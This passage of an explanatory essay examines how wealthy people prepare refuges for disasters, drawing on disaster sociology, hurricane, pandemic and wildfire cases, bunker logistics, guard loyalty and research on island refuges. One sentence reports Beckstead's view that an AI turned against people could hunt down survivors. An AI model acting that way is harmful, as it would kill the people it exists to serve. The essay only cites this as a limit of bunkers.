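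On that evidence, the rich prepare for mostly the same events as other people who prepare. Evan Osnos's interviewees talked about disease, earthquakes, war and the failure of government, and Mills heard nearly all of the same fears from people who store food at home. The clearest difference is the fear of being a target. The "pitchforks" that Max Levchin's acquaintances worried about are a danger mainly to people with a lot to lose, and only people who employ guards have to wonder whether their guards will stay loyal. Concern about AI was once more common among technology executives than among the public, but the Quinnipiac poll suggests that the gap is now small.

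Some rich people prepare for longer than most preppers do. The Survival Condo's developer says it could run indefinitely, whereas most of Mills's preppers had supplies for a few months at most. But the difference may reflect what rich people can afford more than what they expect. Henry, who isn't very rich, planned for three years, while Osnos's wealthy interviewees feared only a temporary breakdown of government. Nobody knows how long a typical billionaire's supplies would last.

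Money makes the most obvious difference. It pays for land abroad, a private aircraft to reach it and staff to maintain it, which an ordinary household could not afford however worried it was. FEMA's comparison by income shows a similar difference on a much smaller scale, since people below the poverty line made plans about as often as everyone else but bought less. The pattern may not extend to billionaires, but it gives some reason to think that a rich person with a refuge and a teacher with a month's stored food differ more in wealth than in their fears.

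## What disasters and refuge studies show about these plans

Many preppers, rich and poor, are partly preparing to defend themselves against other people. Max Levchin's acquaintances feared an uprising against the rich, and the men Douglas Rushkoff met in the desert wanted armed guards to keep out mobs. If mobs are less likely than these preppers think, a refuge will save its owner in fewer disasters, so a disaster would have to be more likely for the refuge to be worth its price.

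### How people behave in disasters

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, American sociologists began studying how people behave in disasters. Government agencies funded the work to find out whether people would panic, and society break down, after a nuclear attack. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, report that by the 1960s researchers had found that panic wasn't a serious problem. Residents did much of the searching and rescuing themselves, put old quarrels aside for a while and committed fewer crimes than usual. In 1972 two pioneers of the field, Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, wrote a magazine article about how badly the public misunderstood people's behavior in disasters.

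Looting is rare in American disasters. When it happens, small groups usually do it in secret, and their neighbours condemn it. People may mistake a man fetching belongings from his own damaged house for a looter. The fear of looters can be dangerous, because some people ignore evacuation warnings to guard their homes.

Hurricane Katrina seems to contradict these findings, and the preppers Michael Mills interviewed mentioned it more than any other disaster. In 2005 the media reported that armed gangs were roaming New Orleans, and repeated groundless stories of murders and child rapes in the Superdome, a stadium where people had taken shelter. Some people did loot shops, many of them for food, water and nappies. But Tierney and colleagues, writing a few months later, found no solid data on how common looting was or how it compared with ordinary crime in the city.

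The reports still did harm. Within three days of the storm, the governor and the mayor told police to pursue lawbreakers instead of concentrating on rescue, while people were still trapped by the flood. Katrina gave preppers good evidence that the government might fail them, but the belief that their neighbours would turn into armed gangs was based largely on rumour.

Sociologists use the term "elite panic" for mistakes like the order to the New Orleans police. Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. They draw on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". In an interview quoted in Schneier's *Elite Panic*, the writer Rebecca Solnit goes further, saying that elites tend to see human nature as selfish and essentially monstrous. That could be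 true of the men who discussed disciplinary collars for their guards. But research on elite panic is mostly about how officials misjudge crowds, so it isn't good evidence of what hedge-fund managers believe.

The mob attack that some wealthy people fear is also more like a riot than a flood. People do loot during riots, openly and in large groups, and others around them may encourage it. But they mostly target shops selling consumer goods, alcohol and groceries, and many go home for meals between bouts of looting. This offers the owner of a remote estate some reassurance, though hungry people who know where a year's food is stored may behave very differently from rioters in a city with full shops.

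St Croix is the most worrying case for refuge owners. After Hurricane Hugo in 1989, large-scale looting broke out on the island but not in other places the storm had hit hard. Quarantelli investigated why. The storm had destroyed most of the buildings and left the government and police almost powerless, and nobody knew when help would come. St Croix also had a lot of crime before the storm, and its tourist economy had sharpened resentment between classes and races. These conditions are close to what Evan Osnos's interviewees feared, and they suggest that inequality can make a disaster more dangerous for the rich.

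Research on local disasters can't show how people would behave after a worldwide collapse, because outside help would not arrive as it eventually did in St Croix and New Orleans. SSRC's *Finding and Framing Katrina* points out that even Katrina was hard to compare with other disasters. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect worse behavior, which is that people behave well partly because others will remember if they don't. A judge who would never normally take a bribe might take one if his life depended on it. Others would then expect to get away with theft, and people would stop making or storing anything that someone could steal.

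Hanson's argument comes from economic theory, while the evidence for cooperation comes from how people have behaved in real disasters. That evidence is strong enough to make fear of mobs a poor reason to buy a refuge for storms, earthquakes or power cuts. Nobody has comparable evidence for a collapse that people believe is permanent.

### Hurricanes, pandemics and wildfires

Wealth has protected people in some smaller disasters. Before Hurricane Irma reached his Caribbean island in September 2017, Richard Branson wrote that its buildings were "really strong" and should handle the weather well. Whole houses then disappeared. Samuelson (2017) reports in *Richard Branson's Private Island Destroyed by Hurricane Irma* that Branson, his guests and his staff survived in the concrete wine cellar. Branson says in his own account, Virgin's *Hurricane Irma*, that the cellar held "very, very fortunately".

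Branson's cellar left nobody else worse off, and he shared it with his staff. It may well have saved lives, though Hurricane Irma killed only four of the roughly 30,000 people in the British Virgin Islands, so nearly everyone without such a cellar also survived.

A cellar can protect its owner during a storm, but rebuilding an island requires a working economy elsewhere. Branson needed other people as soon as the wind dropped. With communications mostly down, he travelled to Puerto Rico to organise aid (Branson, 2017, *Recovering from Hurricane Irma*). He also asked governments for help, explaining that the neighbours could offer none because the storm had devastated every nearby island. He said he needed "an enormous amount of help" to restore power, clean water and food supplies (Lewis, 2017, *Richard Branson Shares Photos of Hurricane Irma’s Destruction*).

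In the spring of 2020, many rich people moved to second homes to avoid COVID-19. A New York Times analysis of mobile-phone data found that about 5% of New Yorkers left the city in March and April. In the richest neighbourhoods, the population fell by 40% or more. Those who left gained space and probably met fewer people, though they also had jobs they could do remotely. Rushkoff cites a newspaper report that property agents were also overwhelmed with enquiries about private islands.

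People who moved to their second homes put local residents at some risk, because they could bring the virus to places with small hospitals. For this reason, Norway temporarily banned people from staying overnight at cabins outside their home district. Dare County, a group of beach communities in North Carolina, kept out non-resident property owners for 45 days. A Virginia couple who owned a beach house there sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the county owed them no compensation. An owner who plans to drive to a refuge in another county could also be kept out, a milder version of the border problem that leads people to buy foreign residency.

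Foreign residency did prove useful in the COVID-19 pandemic. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 to nearly everyone except citizens and residents, so Peter Thiel could still have entered, but most foreigners with enough money for a house there could not. He would have had the same protection from the virus as everyone else in the country. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes a study in which the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams argue that China and Western Australia were successful refuges for the first two years of the pandemic. These refuges depended on public health measures and border controls, and they protected whole populations.

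Money also bought protection in January 2025, when wildfires in and around Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and killed about 30 people. Rick Caruso, a billionaire property developer, hired private firefighters who helped save his shopping centre in Pacific Palisades while much of the neighbourhood burned. It is less clear whether this harmed anyone else. Some hydrants ran dry, and a private crew using them could have left less water for public firefighters, but Caruso's crew reportedly brought its own tankers. Stopping a fire on one property can also protect the house next door, but a crew hired to guard one building may have to stay there even when somebody down the road needs rescuing.

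These people used a wine cellar, a holiday home, a passport and a hired crew, three of which are useful in normal times. None of them needed blast doors or years of food, and they could count on police, hospitals and supply lorries nearby or within reach by air. These cases therefore support the insurance argument for modest preparations much better than the one for a sealed bunker.

An expensive plan can fail at the start, even in a short emergency. Many wealthy people in Manhattan had access to helicopters on 11 September 2001, but the authorities grounded all aircraft immediately after the attacks. Risk & Insurance reports that some of them later bought cars, garage space or boats.

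### Food, power and repairs

Storing food for a long stay is fairly easy. An adult who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day needs about 230 kilograms of dry grain and beans a year. The Survival Condo can hold 75 people, so five years of food for them would weigh about 86 tonnes. At $2 a kilogram, it would cost about $170,000, less than 1% of what Larry Hall spent converting the silo.

Government and private shelters generally have no more than about a year's food, according to Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). One manufacturer, Radius Engineering, says its shelters can protect between 8 and 200 adults for six months to five years. A year's food would far outlast the most dangerous fallout, but smoke from a large nuclear war might reduce harvests for several years.

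Growing food underground is much harder than storing it. A person who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day takes in about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of energy. If lamps and crops together turned 2% of the electricity into food energy, growing that food would take about 130 kilowatt-hours a day, more than four times what an average American household uses. For 75 people, the lamps would draw about 400 kilowatts around the clock. Hydroponic vegetables and farmed fish can usefully supplement stored grain, but a refuge that relied on them indefinitely would need a small power station and a supply of fish feed.

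Nearly all of that electricity would end up as heat. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) warns that an underground refuge will overheat unless it can get rid of its waste heat. It suggests running pipes into the rock, or building near flowing groundwater or in ice. It also considers synthesizing food chemically, which takes less energy than growing plants but might not taste as good.

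Indoor farms can also fail suddenly. A Californian start-up with a rooftop farm can replace a contaminated row of plants by ordering more, but Rushkoff points out that a sealed refuge cannot. He adds that private islands depend on deliveries by air and sea, and that solar panels and water filters need regular servicing and replacement. Owners can store spare parts, but they have to guess years in advance which ones they will need.

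Medical care is another problem that gets worse with time. About one person in 1,000 develops appendicitis each year. Among 75 people, the chance of at least one case is about 0.3% over two weeks and 31% over five years. Antibiotics don't always cure appendicitis, so a refuge that plans for five years needs someone who can perform surgery as well as someone who can fix the pumps.

Nuclear submarines show how long a large group can live in a sealed space. An American crew usually has more than 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days, according to the US Navy figures that Beckstead cites. But the navy chooses and trains the crew, who know their machinery well, and the submarine returns to port for food and repairs. Residents of a luxury bunker would be trying to stay inside much longer, with less practice and nowhere to go for supplies or repairs.

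### Why the guards should obey

A former bodyguard of a billionaire with a bunker told the BBC that if the worst happened, the security team's first priority would be to "eliminate" the boss and get into the bunker themselves. The BBC reported that he didn't seem to be joking. He had presumably thought about the question more than most people, but one anonymous man's remark doesn't show what most guards would do.

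Guards obey their employer today because they expect to be paid next month, want a good reference and would go to prison for killing him or her. A collapse would remove all three reasons. The owner's money would be worthless, but the guards would want the owner's supplies and have the weapons and skill to take them.

The remedies that the men in the desert considered all have obvious weaknesses. A guard could get the secret combination to the food supply by threatening the owner's children. Whoever controlled the disciplinary collars would be vulnerable while asleep, and loyal guards might well stop being loyal once they had to wear one. Robots wouldn't need to be paid, but they would need repairs, and whoever could repair or reprogram them would have the power that the guards have now.

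Rushkoff's advice to befriend the guards is more promising. People in disasters usually help those around them, and guards who had known the owner's family for years might find it hard to turn on them. An owner could reduce the risk further by bringing the guards' families inside and giving everyone an equal claim to the food. A dozen guards with families of four would add 48 people, who would need about 11 tonnes of dry food a year if they all ate as much as adults.

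Sharing the refuge this way would solve most of the problem by making the owner less important, which the men in the desert may not have wanted. Hedge fund experience would probably not help an owner much, but one who can treat illness, grow food or settle arguments might still be worth following.

The guard problem arises mainly in long collapses. During a hurricane or a month of unrest, guards can expect wages and courts to return, so they will probably do their jobs. They are least reliable in a permanent collapse, which is what an armed compound is meant for. An owner who judges a refuge by how well its staff behave in normal times, or even in a storm, will overestimate its benefit.

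### Refuges for the human race

Some researchers have studied whether refuges could save humanity from extinction. Such a refuge would have to meet a much higher standard than an ordinary buyer needs, but the researchers examine practical questions that sellers tend to avoid.

Hanson starts from the pattern that for many kinds of disaster, the chance of one with a severity greater than s is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

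where k and α are constants. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41, so wars at least ten times as deadly happen about 39% as often. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from the very largest wars. If the pattern continues beyond anything in the historical record, it eventually reaches wars that could kill nearly everyone.

A refuge can help in such a disaster only if some people are much better able to survive than others. Hanson illustrates this with the equation

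1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the world's population, S is the disaster's severity and D is the number of people it kills. If S equals T, half the population dies. If S is 99 times T, 99% die. A few people survive even extreme disasters because they live far away, have supplies or are unusually healthy. If everyone were equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that killed most people would kill them all, and a refuge would make no difference.

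With these assumptions, Hanson estimates a yearly chance of about one in 500,000 that a disaster leaves fewer than 100 people alive. This is about 2,000 times smaller than the yearly chance of catastrophe that would make the $40,000 household shelter worth buying for one person. Someone who buys a refuge to stay alive should mostly think about disasters that millions of other people would survive.

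Beckstead doubts that refuges would often save humanity. He argues that some disasters would destroy the refuge too, and that others would leave enough people alive outside for humanity to recover without it. He puts earthquakes and hurricanes among the disasters humanity could recover from without a refuge, although Hanson had included them among the dangers. The pattern Hanson relies on can't hold for ever-larger earthquakes, because rock breaks before it can store enough energy for one much larger than magnitude 9.6.

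This objection doesn't apply to private buyers. Branson had good reason to shelter from Irma in a cellar, even though the hurricane didn't threaten humanity's survival. Beckstead's point about disasters that destroy the refuge does apply to private buyers. He thinks an AI that had turned against people could easily find and kill any survivors. Ilya Sutskever's proposed bunker might have protected OpenAI's scientists from people who wanted to attack or rob them, but probably not from a hostile AI. Henry's filtered tent makes more sense because it is meant to protect against a pathogen, whoever or whatever makes it.

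After a collapse in food production, private stores would be a tiny part of the food left in grain silos, farms and homes. Beckstead thinks a refuge's main advantage might be that it was secret and isolated enough to keep its food while everyone else fought over theirs or shared it too thinly. The refuge would then help humanity survive by withholding food from most people. L. C. McHugh defended a similar rule for families in 1961, though he wanted to save the families themselves rather than the species.

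A refuge meant to restart civilisation would need enough people with the right skills, as well as food. Hanson assumes that at least 100 people would have to survive close together, partly because groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. He suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people can't run a modern economy and might not even be able to support farming at first. They could take turns living in the refuge and practising their skills outside. Baum and colleagues add that some people should live there all the time, because a disaster might come without warning.

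| What the refuge needs | What private refuges have |
|---|---|
| At least 100 people living close together | The Survival Condo holds 75; a family estate holds far fewer |
| People who can hunt, gather and farm by hand | Buyers qualify by paying; JC Cole's planned farms are an exception |
| Residents all year round | A few dozen Vivos bunkers have full-time residents |
| Food until harvests recover | Usually a year or less |
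| Isolation and secrecy | The Survival Condo gives tours, and Mark Zuckerberg's estate is famous |
| Little or no dependence on the surface | Wind turbines, air intakes and deliveries |

The Vivos site in South Dakota could come closest to having enough people if more of its bunkers were occupied. Beckstead thinks a refuge might be useful after a collapse because it would keep a well-coordinated group of people together with food and skills. With so many lawsuits between its tenants and owner, Vivos doesn't seem well prepared to keep such a group together.

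Large numbers of separate family bunkers wouldn't make a good refuge either. Hanson warns that if survivors were scattered around the world and couldn't reach each other, humanity might need many thousands of them. Beckstead notes that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already know how to live without modern supplies. They might do better than most bunker owners at keeping the species alive, but they would be less likely to rebuild an industrial economy.

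Private refuges could still help neighbours in smaller disasters. An owner could open a storm shelter to the street, store antibiotics for a local clinic or let a village use the generator. These uses need no special design, but the owner would have to tell people that the refuge exists.

### Whole countries as refuges

Several of the rich people chose an island instead of a bunker, and research partly supports that choice. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, looked for island countries that could feed themselves after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike had blocked out much of the sun. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) lists Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the five best able to do so. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential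 Biological Threats* uses a separate index to rate refuges against a catastrophic pandemic, on which Australia scored 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

Even so, Boyd and Wilson disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions after a nuclear winter. They think food would not be the country's main problem. Trucks carry nearly all of New Zealand's food, but the country imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. It also imports tyres, lubricating oil, fertiliser and electronics, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. If trade stopped for long enough, they think, the country could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming.

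The remoteness that attracts buyers would therefore become a disadvantage if ships stopped coming. A rich owner with stored diesel and spare parts might manage for longer than the neighbours, but would eventually need their farms, roads and hospitals. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggest that a very remote island with underground shelters could protect people better than a mainland bunker in some catastrophes. Zuckerberg's shelter on Kauai fits part of that description, but Hawaii has major military bases that an enemy might attack.

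Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of places in *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics and similar dangers. They found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries. They warn that the literature is too thin to rank places definitively.

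Jehn and colleagues also found that good government, trust and low inequality help a society survive most kinds of catastrophe, perhaps more than its natural surroundings do. Among places that aren't islands, those with less income inequality had fewer excess deaths during COVID-19. Equal societies differ from unequal ones in many other ways, so lower inequality may not be the cause. But these findings give someone choosing a refuge a reason to consider the people who live nearby, as well as the water supply and the distance from Moscow.

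A billionaire with a house in New Zealand could act on this by paying for fuel reserves, spare parts or a small biofuel plant for the whole district. That would improve the owner's own chances in a long emergency, partly because some of the neighbours would survive and could help with repairs. According to the University of Otago, when Boyd and Wilson published their study, they knew of no national plan for this kind of catastrophe and didn't know whether anyone had considered who should get rationed supplies first.
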